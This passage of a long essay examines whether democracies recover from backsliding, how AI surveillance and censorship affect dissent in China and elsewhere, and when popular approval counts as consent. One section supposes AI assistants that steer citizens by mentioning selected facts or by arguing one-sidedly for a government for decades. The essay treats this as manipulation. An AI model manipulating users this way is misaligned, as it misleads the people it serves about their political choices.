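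Bianchi and colleagues use a strict test, however. They count a recovery as failed if the country's score drops by more than 0.05 within five years, which is half the drop that Nord and colleagues require to count an episode. A country can fail this test and still be able to vote out its government. Later events have also been mixed. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies Zambia as an autocracy again, only four years after an opposition victory, as Bianchi and colleagues feared. But Sri Lanka, one of their main examples of a failed recovery, has since forced out a president, elected an outsider and reached the highest democracy score in its history.

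In *Alarm or Caution*, Somer and McCoy (2026) report a much lower rate of recovery than V-Dem's 70%. Of 25 countries that have gone through democratic backsliding since 1990, only four have regained their original quality of democracy. Somer and McCoy study gradual erosion under elected governments, whereas V-Dem's turnarounds also include recoveries from short military coups and from wartime occupation, as in Denmark. Gradual erosion under an elected government looks more like what AI would probably bring to a democracy, so four in 25 may be the better guide, though the sample is small and some of the other 21 countries may yet recover.

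The record is more encouraging over longer periods. Argentina's most repressive dictatorship took power in 1976 and fell in 1983, but V-Dem does not count the recovery as a turnaround because it came six years after the decline. V-Dem also excludes Chile and the Philippines because Pinochet and Marcos ruled for too long, yet both countries later became democracies. The V-Dem brief calls reversal "close to impossible" after ten years of autocratisation. That may be true of a quick return to the old system, but it is too strong if it means that a people can never regain self-government.

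So the narrow view is well supported for a loss in one country. Such a loss does great harm and often lasts years, sometimes decades, but the historical record does not suggest that it is usually permanent.

### What the recoveries depended on

All these recoveries took place in states that needed people to run them. If AI removed whatever made recovery possible, past recovery rates would be weak evidence about the future.

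The V-Dem brief attributes most recent recoveries to some combination of independent courts, fair elections, united opposition parties, mass protest and foreign support. In a study of Poland, Brazil, Zambia and Senegal, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found two critical factors: civic groups that could tell citizens about the damage to their democracy, and opposition parties that formed coalitions and won over new voters. Soldiers' refusal to follow orders is not a main factor in either account.

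Soldiers and police may still matter more than these lists suggest, because an election removes a ruler only if the people with weapons accept the result. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election to a coalition of nine parties. A court later convicted him of attempting a coup, and the former heads of the army and air force testified that they had refused to take part. In South Korea in December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but lawmakers got inside and voted to end it within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that did exactly what the president ordered might have kept the lawmakers out.

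Human soldiers sometimes act against democracy, as in the recent coups in Burkina Faso and Niger, so automating an army would remove one cause of democratic breakdown along with one means of recovery. Some rulers also leave without anyone having to disobey them. Botswana's governing party lost the 2024 election after nearly sixty years in power and handed over peacefully. But it is hard to know how much such rulers are influenced by the expectation that soldiers and officials would not help them stay.

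AI could weaken some of the other conditions sooner, because that would not require replacing an army. Zambia's opposition won in 2021 after what Nord and colleagues call "underground" mobilisation, which is difficult if software can identify organisers from their phones and movements. Civic groups also need to be able to reach citizens to warn them. Some autocrats have fallen because they overestimated their popularity and called a referendum. Closer monitoring of the public might have warned them, though prediction systems in authoritarian states also make errors. Courts are different, because governments have long captured them simply by appointing loyal judges.

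A regime could do lasting damage by suppressing its opposition only temporarily. In the V-Dem brief, countries that recovered halted their democratic decline about four years after it began, on average, and reversed it after about six. If surveillance delayed the opposition for ten years, many of the judges, editors and party organisers who might have led a recovery would have retired or emigrated. Past recoveries may instead have been quick because weak autocrats fall early whatever the opposition does. But if timing does matter, even fairly crude AI could lower the chance of recovery.

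AI inside one country would not remove support from abroad. That would take a change in many countries at once, and the historical record is least useful for judging such a change because every recovery since 1900 happened in a world that still had democracies. *Democracy Report 2026* counts 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic, and finds that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies. There are still 87 democracies, so the world is far from the case that Ord and Caplan fear, but the help available to the next country that needs it is probably shrinking.

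The contented country is a different problem, because past recoveries began with people who wanted their old institutions back. Nord and colleagues include this in their definition of a turnaround, which must be a reaction against the decline that came before it. In the contented country, anyone could found a party tomorrow, and it could compete without any soldier having to disobey an order. Recovery would be easier there than in Brazil or Zambia, but nobody is trying to bring it about.

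## When political agreement counts as consent

Nobody in the contented country wants the opposition back. Someone who sees a low-conflict society as a benefit could say that its people approve of their government and so have lost nothing they care about. Those who think the country has lost self-government reply that the government may have produced that approval. Bell needs to answer this objection too, because he wanted a referendum to show that people accept meritocracy.

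People may pretend to approve of their rulers, and researchers have ways to estimate how many do. People may also approve sincerely because of something their rulers did to them. This is harder to detect, and it is also hard to define.

### Acceptance that power produces

Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, starts from Hobbes's problem of how to secure order and safety. He argues that a state that keeps order by terrorising some of its subjects has become part of the problem. Any state therefore owes each subject an explanation of how its rule differs from successful domination, and pointing to its own strength does not provide one. Under what Williams calls the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of the explanation does not count if the coercive power it is meant to justify produced that acceptance.

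A guard who beats a prisoner until he agrees that guards may beat prisoners has gained no authority. A government that ran every school and newspaper, and used them to teach that only it could keep the peace, would be in a similar position if people came to believe it. Williams admits that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power, since rulers can benefit from a belief they did not cause. In *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he warns that further argument is needed to show that a society works as it does in order to benefit the people at the top.

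Williams considered societies where a religious hierarchy rules, or women have subordinate roles, and most people accept this without protest. He thought the arrangement might violate human rights if the shared beliefs are a device for keeping the stronger group in power. If everyone is caught up in the same mistaken beliefs, he thought the society is further from unjust coercion, though he would still criticize it. The contented country looks more like this second case, unless somebody has been steering the AI assistants.

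People would need free speech to find out whether political agreement is freely given. Williams defends free speech because, without true information and criticism, neither citizens nor outsiders can tell what is going on. He also notes that efficient censorship may involve little open coercion. A government that censors its critics therefore destroys the best evidence that its people accept it freely.

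### Every belief has a cause

The obvious objection is that other people and institutions shape everyone's beliefs. Children learn arithmetic in schools that the law makes them attend, and this does not discredit arithmetic. Citizens of democracies learn in state schools that democracy is a good system. If agreement did not count as consent whenever power had helped produce it, no government could ever have its people's consent. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

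Williams accepted much of this. He called successful education "a benign form of seduction" and doubted that anyone could separate persuasion from power altogether. For the same reason he rejected a proposal by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who asked what people would agree on in a discussion free of illegitimate power. Williams saw no way to say in general, before the discussion began, which kinds of power were illegitimate. His own test is whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. In *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique* he imagines a disadvantaged group reasoning in four steps:

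1. They believe that the system they live under is basically just.
2. They notice that they believe this only because members of the more powerful group trained them to.
3. They see that these instructors are in a position to pronounce on the system's justice only if the system is in fact just.
4. They realise that the instructors' belief in their own authority has good explanations that do not require the system to be just.

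After the fourth step, they have no reason left to accept what the instructors told them. The instructors may be sincere, having learned the same story from their own teachers.

The same reasoning does not discredit belief in arithmetic. Teachers have no obvious motive for teaching that seven eights are 56 unless it is true, and a pupil who doubts it can check by counting. This suggests the best reply to the objection, which is that a cause discredits a belief when it would have produced the belief whether or not it was true and the believer has no other way to check. Belief in democracy can pass this test if former pupils can read critics such as Bell, compare their country with others and vote for a party that wants a different constitution. The belief would fail in a democracy that allowed none of these things, so the test does not favour democracies by definition.

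The principle is hard to apply because somebody has to judge what people would conclude on reflection. If the imagined reflection uses only their present beliefs, almost any belief passes, but if it uses an outside critic's beliefs, the critic decides the result in advance. Williams proposed starting from people's present beliefs and imagining criticism that works on them step by step. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that this principle is a standard for beliefs, whereas Williams had promised to draw his standards from political life. That is a problem for Williams's system, but much less of one for judging how much a population's approval proves.

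Williams also conceded that it is not foolish to believe that every effective political order depends on some mystification, and he only hoped that this was untrue. If it is true, no government would keep its support once people fully understood it.

### Wanting what is available

Approval can also be distorted without anyone teaching people to approve. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He called the result an adaptive preference, a desire that has shrunk to fit what is available without the person noticing. Someone in the policed country who cannot have an independent newspaper may stop wanting one because it is unpleasant to keep wanting it. She would then truthfully tell a pollster that she was satisfied.

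Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Somebody who has lived in both the city and the countryside, and prefers the countryside, will usually keep that preference if the city becomes available again. An adapted preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns, so one way to test contentment is to restore the option and see whether people take it. People in the contented country can already found a party, which is some evidence that their contentment isn't adapted, but they might have lost interest because they came to think a new party could never win. Williams's principle can miss adaptation because it can happen without a ruler intending it.

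Manipulation does require someone who exerts influence. Persuaders offer reasons and leave people to weigh them, whereas manipulators bypass people's judgement or exploit its weaknesses. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), argue that manipulation differs from persuasion because its influence is hidden. On that view, an AI assistant that mentioned crime and the opposition together whenever it detected that a user was tired and frightened would be manipulating her, even if its crime figures were correct. Williams's test leads to the same conclusion, because the trick would probably stop working once she understood it, whereas a sound argument would still be sound after she learned who made it and why.

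Selecting which facts a citizen hears is harder to classify. Suppose ten facts bear on whether a law is good. Each of the four in favour should double the odds that it is, and each of the six against should halve them. If a citizen starts undecided and her assistant tells her only the four favourable facts, she will reach odds of 16 to 1, or 94% confidence. If she heard all ten, she would be 20% confident. Nobody has lied to her, and she has reasoned correctly from what she heard. But she would stop trusting the 94% if she found out that her assistant had left out the case against the law, so hidden selection should be classed as manipulation even when every argument is honest.

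### Ten people and a protest

These are all ways of coming to approve sincerely. Where a government punishes its opponents, many people may only pretend to approve. The economist Timur Kuran used this pretence in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. He reports that the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in a study from September 1977, sixteen months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

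In Kuran's model, people who choose which side to support in public know that their own choice will hardly affect the outcome. They weigh the rewards and punishments that come from each side against the discomfort of pretending. Let *x* be a person's private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and let *S* be the share of people she expects to support the opposition. She joins the opposition when

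*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

*F* is what she gains in reputation from siding with the opposition, *f* is what she gains from siding with the government, and *N* is the value to her of being honest. The gain from joining either side rises as that side grows, so she switches at some level of *S*. The sociologist Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had called this point a threshold, meaning the number or proportion of others who must act before a given person does.

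Suppose ten people all privately want a new government. Anyone who protests alone suffers 10 units of harm, and each other protester reduces that harm by one unit. Someone who would accept 8 units to stop pretending will join once two others are protesting, so her threshold is 2. Only the boldest person has a threshold of 0. He protests, but nobody joins him because everyone else's threshold is at least 2.

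Then the police humiliate the second person's brother, and her wish to stop pretending rises to 9 units. Her threshold falls to 1, so she joins. Two protesters are enough for the third person, three for the fourth, and four for the fifth and sixth. The rest follow until all ten are protesting.

| Situation | Thresholds of the ten people | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 7, 9 | 1 |
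| The second person becomes bolder | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 7, 9 | 10 |
| Monitoring raises every threshold by one | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10 | 0 |

Before the police humiliated the brother, a visitor would have seen one protester and nine quiet citizens, the same as in a country with one malcontent and nine sincere supporters. Counting protesters therefore cannot settle whether a quiet country is full of hidden opponents, and the model does not settle it either. Crowds of protesters can also mislead. Kuran points out that many of the Shah's supporters went over to Khomeini as the Shah's defeat came to look likely, though those who most preferred the Shah held out longest.

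Now suppose the government buys an AI monitoring system that makes punishment more certain and so raises everyone's threshold for protesting by one. Nobody is willing to go first, and if the boldest person went out anyway, nobody would follow him, because the next person now needs two others. The country has gone from ten protesters to none without anyone changing their mind about the government. Deterring only the boldest person would have had the same result.

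Monitoring could also make people angrier and so lower their thresholds, as repression sometimes does. After British troops massacred a crowd at Amritsar in 1919, opponents of British rule across India mobilised. But people can react only to what they can see. In the simulations in *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions* (2013), a small shock was less likely to set off a revolution when citizens had few connections with one another. Hiding the first protester from the next person who might join helps the government as much as using police to frighten that person.

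Governments can also silence people by changing what they believe about one another. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* reports an experiment in which people watched video clips about a law. The clips seem to have affected their willingness to comment on it largely by changing what they believed others thought. Before watching, participants rated themselves more tolerant of opposition to the law than they believed other people were.

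Rulers have often known more about hidden opinion than citizens have. *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran's later article on the revolutions in eastern Europe, cites an official bulletin that circulated opinion polls in communist Czechoslovakia. Every issue carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to their friends. A government that used AI to read private messages could estimate everybody's threshold, while each citizen still saw only nine quiet neighbours.

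### Estimating hidden opposition

A list experiment lets people disagree with a government without admitting it. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. People in the first group see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second see the same three and a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell whether a particular person agreed with it, unless that person agreed with all four statements or none.

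The most detailed results for China come from two online surveys in June and November 2020, each of about 2,000 people. The researchers used quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province, and asked the same questions directly and then as lists. Hickel's *Support for government in China* reports that support for Xi was 65% to 70% when measured with the lists.

| Statement | Agreement when asked directly, June 2020 | Estimate from lists |
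|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

When the researchers asked directly about protest, 64% of people said they would not take part, and only 8% of those gave fear as the reason. On the lists, nearly 40% of all respondents indicated that fear kept them from protesting. Ethnic minorities expressed more support for Xi than Han Chinese did when asked directly, but about 20 percentage points less on the lists. This is consistent with the groups that have the most to fear hiding their views the most.

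The researchers call their estimates of support an upper bound because some people may have feared online surveillance even when answering a list. That holds only if fear is the main source of error. Respondents who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four. The difference of 0.5 looks like 50% agreement, so careless answers make a popular leader seem less popular. But about three in five respondents would have to answer at random to lower Xi's support from 94% to 67%, and more than nine in ten to produce the drop for China's system of government. The results also hardly changed when the researchers left out inattentive people. Carelessness may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

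Results vary among other list experiments in China. Hickel cites one from 2013 in which trust in the national government was only 4 points lower than under direct questioning. Later ones he cites found 62% trust in national leaders, 66% confidence in the national government and 77% support for it. The questions and samples differed, so these figures do not show a trend. In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues estimated Vladimir Putin's support at roughly 80% with list experiments and 87% with direct questions. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor pooled 21 studies and found that people in authoritarian countries overstate their support by 14 points on average.

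Researchers can also compare how often people answer "don't know" to questions about the regime and to harmless political questions, as *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) does. It cites experiments in which telling Chinese respondents that the Communist Party was affiliated with the survey did not make their answers more politically correct. They may not have been afraid, or they may have assumed from the start that the Party would see their answers.

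Together, the experiments suggest that people in China overstate their support for the government, but that many do support it. A gap of 25 points or more means that direct questions may miss two or three opponents in every ten people. At least half of the respondents still seem to support the government when they can safely deny it, though a list experiment does not show how they came to support it.

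### Sincere approval after one-sided persuasion

In the contented country, a list experiment would find no hidden opposition, since people there say what they think. Kuran's threshold model would not help either, because it takes private preferences as given. But pressure on what people say can eventually change what they think. Living Economics, an educational website, summarises this as the "unthinkable" becoming the "unthought". Suppose people stop saying that women should have the same education as men, because others would find the idea immoral. Their children, who never hear the idea, may not think of it, and so may sincerely agree with a view their parents were afraid to dispute.

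Suppose that for forty years every AI assistant in the contented country had argued more fully for the government than against it. If the government secretly ordered this, Williams's four steps apply almost unchanged. Citizens would learn that they approve of the government because of what the assistants told them, that the government chose what the assistants said, and that it would have made the same choice if it governed badly. Their approval, however strong, would therefore not count as consent.

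If the assistants were one-sided because of an accident of training, Williams's principle gives no grounds for blaming a ruler. But the citizen with 94% confidence in a law that deserves 20% is just as badly informed as if someone had ordered it, and still has not had the fair chance to judge that Dahl requires.

The hardest case is one in which the government really is good and people would still approve of it if they heard the arguments they are missing. Its defenders can say that those arguments would not have changed a single vote, but the fact that people would have given informed consent does not mean that they did. If a surgeon doesn't mention that a patient could take a drug instead, the operation may go well, and she might have chosen it anyway, but she never had the chance to refuse it knowing the alternative. Similarly, the government has policies that suit its people but lacks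 the authority that their informed agreement would have given it. As with Ord's desired dystopia, how much that matters depends on whether self-government has value beyond its effect on people's welfare.

It would also be hard to establish that people would go on approving. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, warns that a disposition to accept a regime may itself be a product of power, and the same could be true of the standards by which people judge its critics. Someone who has learned since childhood that critics are cranks will still think so after listening to one for an hour. Approval that survived a single evening of counterarguments would therefore prove little. It would be much stronger evidence if it survived several years in which rival newspapers and assistants competed for the same readers, and some of those readers changed their minds and organised. That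 test would require people who believed the other side well enough to argue it, and after forty years the contented country may have none.

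## How far AI surveillance and censorship reduce dissent

In Kuran's model, a monitoring system that made everyone a little more cautious could stop a protest without changing anyone's mind. It is hard to tell whether real systems do this. Contracts, search logs and leaked reports document what police buy and how they use it, but measuring the effect requires knowing how many people would have protested without surveillance. Comparing places does not help much, because police tend to buy surveillance where they expect unrest, so the most closely watched cities could have the most protests even if surveillance reduces protest.

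### Weather and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) gets around this problem in China by comparing 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The episodes come from a database that software compiles from news reports. About 28,000 of the contracts were between public security agencies and makers of facial-recognition AI.

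The contracts show that police buy AI in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on one city) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks.

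Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether police AI reduced unrest. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, and storms do not depend on how much AI the police have bought. The researchers used a statistical procedure to find the combinations of local weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. They then checked whether conditions that favoured unrest led to less of it where police already had more AI.

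Where police had more AI, unrest rose less when conditions favoured it. With an average amount of police AI, conditions one standard deviation more favourable to unrest than usual were associated with 0.92 to 0.95 standard deviations more unrest. One standard deviation more AI reduced that increase by 0.23 to 0.27 standard deviations, or about a quarter. Two of the four estimates are significant only at the 10% level, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Cameras alone made no clear difference, but cameras and AI together cut the increase by more than half.

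A well-run prefecture might buy more AI and also have fewer protests for other reasons. To check for this, Beraja and colleagues ran a placebo test on AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and state banks, which should not deter protesters. Its estimated effect was about a fifth as large as that of public security AI and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A history of unrest did not explain the result either.

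AI seems to have kept unrest from getting worse in bad quarters but to have had little effect on its usual level. In average conditions, prefectures with more AI had almost exactly as much unrest as the others, and those with more of both AI and cameras had somewhat more, perhaps because police had bought them as tension rose. Only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, but the results were similar for each kind.

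Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI supplies part of the Chinese state's coercive capacity, but they do not think it is the main reason for China's political stability. They also conclude that repression helps the AI industry. Companies that won police contracts after unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, finds that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, above all in years of unrest. These purchases coincide with a decline in the buyers' institutions, but they may be a symptom of that decline rather than its cause.

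Xu Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, found that as Chinese counties acquired digital surveillance systems, their governments arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its committed opponents has less need to keep everybody else satisfied. If that is right, surveillance reduces people's influence even over matters that nobody was protesting about, an effect that a count of protests would miss. All three studies use data from before police had large language models.

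### Rare opponents and false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that surveillance can chill speech and identify opponents, but doubt that it can predict and prevent opposition on a large scale. A predictive system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to set the score at which the police act. If this threshold is low, the police catch more opponents but also harass innocent people, who may turn against the government. Raising it spares innocent people but means the police miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

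The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 10 million people would organise a protest if they could. At a low threshold, the system flags 90% of these organisers and 1% of everyone else. Raising the threshold reduces those rates to 50% and 0.01%.

| System | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
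| Low threshold | 900 | 100 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| High threshold | 500 | 500 | about 1,000 | 33% |
| Better AI | 900 | 100 | about 1,000 | 47% |

At the low threshold, the system wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary people, but more than 99 of every 100 people the police visit have done nothing. The high threshold leaves half of the organisers free, and in Kuran's model a single bold person can be enough to start a revolt.

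The effect of false alarms depends on what the police do next. A hundred thousand phone calls would cause less anger than a hundred thousand arrests, and a regime that did not fear anger could choose the low threshold. Anastasopoulos and Lian think most regimes do fear it and therefore swing between low and high thresholds, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". In their account, local officials crack down too widely because their superiors judge them on stability. When people react, the central government loosens the controls until the next sensitive moment.

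People also adapt by wearing masks, using coded language or moving from public posts to private chats. In the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, Anastasopoulos says that much of AI's power comes from people's belief that it sees everything, which he calls a bluff. If he is right, activists can reduce its effect by teaching people what the system misses, without disabling any cameras.

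### The White Paper protests and the end of zero-covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's "zero-covid" policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, and monitoring systems flagged an enormous number of people as possible risks. Protests broke out in November 2022 and reached 21 provinces and more than 200 campuses, according to Thornton's *The A4 Movement* (2023). Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to delete. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the restrictions.

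The protests show that one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems could not prevent a national movement. They are weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma, because the health systems flagged people who might spread a virus, not dissidents, and people would probably have hated the lockdowns even if every flag had been correct. The protests may not have ended the policy. Thornton thinks they affected when the decision was made but were not its main cause, and Anastasopoulos and Lian mention that the policy was also straining the economy and the administration.

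In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned people's health codes red to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. The city's disciplinary body found that they had changed 1,317 people's codes. The public was outraged, the city punished five officials, and depositors held a large protest the next month anyway. The officials had mostly targeted the people they meant to. A more accurate system would not have spared them the backlash, because people objected to the use of a health measure against anyone with a grievance.

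Police did better after the White Paper protests. That December, *The New York Times* reported that police were using phone data and facial recognition to find participants. This is much easier than prediction. Suppose police find that 2,000 phones were near a protest, and that 500 of the owners joined it. With the same error rates as the low threshold in the table, a system would flag 450 protesters and only 15 bystanders, so 97% of its flags would be right.

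Beraja and colleagues found that AI can deter protests even when it predicts them poorly. This may be because people who expect the police to identify them afterwards have a reason to stay at home.

### Whether stronger AI would solve the problem

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that more data and better engineering will not make the dilemma disappear. They are right that any imperfect system makes some errors, but the errors could become few enough for a regime to tolerate. The bottom row of the table gives a hypothetical example. A regime might achieve this by having a language model read the private messages of everyone the low threshold flags, which would otherwise take thousands of officers. If the model cleared 99% of the innocent people and almost none of the organisers, false alarms would drop from 100,000 to 1,000.

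AI might also make officials more obedient. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) presents an argument he developed with the security researcher Bruce Schneier. Dictators need subordinates but cannot trust them, and they often appoint loyal but mediocre people because capable ones are the most dangerous. AI could let a dictator replace some officials or monitor them more closely, for example by flagging a change in someone's spending. Either would make it harder for local officials to manipulate the figures they report to their superiors.

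Better AI would help governments less against unplanned protests. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) describes one in Chongqing that June. Animal rights activists had found signs that a local man was adopting cats and dogs in order to kill them, and dozens of people went to his building. Police detained some of them, which drew more people, and the protest lasted four days before police broke it up. The monitor has recorded at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to a child, an animal or another victim brought hundreds of people into the streets. Most participants probably had no intention of protesting a week beforehand, so even AI that perfectly understood their messages would have found no sign of a protest.

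Stronger AI would probably reduce the dilemma more for organised opposition, which takes time and leaves traces, than for sudden outrage. Sudden outrage can frighten a local government, but lasting influence over national policy usually requires organisation.

The dilemma also depends on a government having something to lose when it angers people. If loyal machines replaced its soldiers and workers, as in the arguments about lock-in, false alarms would do the government much less harm.

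### Counting protests in a censored country

Continued protests in China raise doubts about how well surveillance suppresses dissent. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that recorded dissent there continued to rise as digital control deepened. According to Tibetan Review, an analysis for Sky News found 48% more protests in the first eleven months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

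Freedom House recorded 846 protests and other acts of dissent in China from April to June 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. It thinks censorship explains much of the fall. In February the government had ordered social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that this halved the number of posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. If every recorded protest had come from such posts, halving them could have reduced the count by about this much even if the number of protests hadn't changed.

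The earlier rise is also a poor measure of surveillance's effect. Freedom House found that protests over unpaid wages rose 60% in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year, and it attributes the increase to a slowing economy. As Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge, surveillance may have prevented a larger increase.

Homeowners led 36% of the protests in the second quarter of 2026, workers 24% and rural residents 18%. Typical complaints concerned management fees, wages and land, and only a few protests challenged the Communist Party's right to rule. Carrozza and colleagues think surveillance has made it much harder to organise anonymously. Together these findings suggest that the country has a good deal of dissent, such as protests against property managers, but very little pluralism, with people unable to form political parties.

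Censorship can also weaken dissent by keeping people from learning what there is to object to. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) by giving university students in Beijing free software for getting past China's internet controls. On its own, the software had almost no effect, because few students used it to read blocked news. Students who were also temporarily encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it after the encouragement stopped, which indicates that censorship had worked partly because students did not know what they were missing. These students also became better informed and more critical of the government.

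Sudden censorship can backfire. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users obtained software to get around the block, and some then discovered other sites that had been blocked for years. AI makes it easier to censor without people noticing, since a system can make a post harder to find instead of removing it. The Chinese government still deletes a lot. Freedom House found that two-thirds of 2,970 Douyin posts about protests in the second half of 2025 had disappeared.

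### Surveillance of protesters in democracies

AI surveillance and censorship tools are no longer confined to a few repressive states. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The scores cover surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, with or without AI. They rose in the United States, Argentina and Italy as well as in China and Russia. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) cites facial recognition in Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom as examples of authoritarian use.

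The best-documented American case is Flock Safety's network of licence-plate cameras, which lets police search the records of thousands of agencies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained logs of more than 12 million searches made between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests, and many officers gave no reason beyond the word "protest". During the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration, police in Tempe, Arizona, appear to have searched for any red vehicle on the road within a certain period. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes a dashboard, shown to police in a webinar, that combined traffic data, plans of nearby buildings and video from inside businesses.

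Hundreds of searches are a tiny share of 12 million, though the true number is probably higher, because officers gave vague reasons such as "investigation" for about a fifth of the searches EFF reviewed. Some of the hundreds concerned real crimes, including threats against the protesters. EFF says that the tracking undeniably chills the animal rights activists whom police singled out, but the logs record only what officers did, not whether anyone stayed at home. The October demonstrations were, by some estimates, among the largest in American history. Surveillance can deter only people who know or suspect that it exists, and most of the marchers had probably never heard of the searches.

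In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify and fine people who took part. Hungarians knew about the threat, but well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, far more than usual, and voters later removed the government. The turnout shows that the threat of facial recognition can fail badly as a deterrent, at least where people still have courts, elections and safety in numbers. The threat may have kept some people away, such as teachers who feared for their jobs, while the ban drew in others who would not otherwise have come.

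Surveillance has not ended mass protest elsewhere, either. Feldstein and Joshi cite Nepal and Bangladesh, where young people who organised with smartphones and social media forced their leaders from office. *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026* (Mantoiu, 2026) reports unrest in more than 70 countries in 2025. Carrozza and colleagues worry most about partly democratic countries. China spent decades building a network of police stations and neighbourhood committees. A government without such a network can now buy much of the digital part of a surveillance system ready-made, and a later government may find it hard to remove.

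### Language models against exiles

Governments also pursue critics who have moved abroad, a practice known as transnational repression. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish reports on "cyber special operations". The reports claimed that 300 people worked on such operations in one province alone. They described over 100 tactics, such as filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, and said operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a critic. The units reportedly also used AI to profile targets and to translate and write posts, mostly with Chinese models that they ran themselves.

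OpenAI found traces of several of these operations. One report mentioned a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and false announcements of his death did spread online in 2023. Anthropic disclosed another case in September 2026. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes it as a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that misused the Claude models.

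The effect on the exiles is much less certain. The user's reports said that some had lost followers, posted less or given up, but an official writing to superiors has reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI could not check most of the claims. The public posts drew little engagement. One unit reported making more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. Several of the best-known targets were still posting in November 2025. But this is weak evidence about the effect of private intimidation, because a threat to a dissident's parents is much harder to ignore than a post that few people read.

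### What people stop doing when they feel watched

Researchers have measured chilling effects more directly, mostly in cases that didn't involve AI. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the American government collected. Reading the articles was lawful and nobody had been punished for it, so the drop is good evidence that surveillance alone can discourage people from lawful reading, though fading news interest may explain part of it. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller decline in Google searches for sensitive terms.

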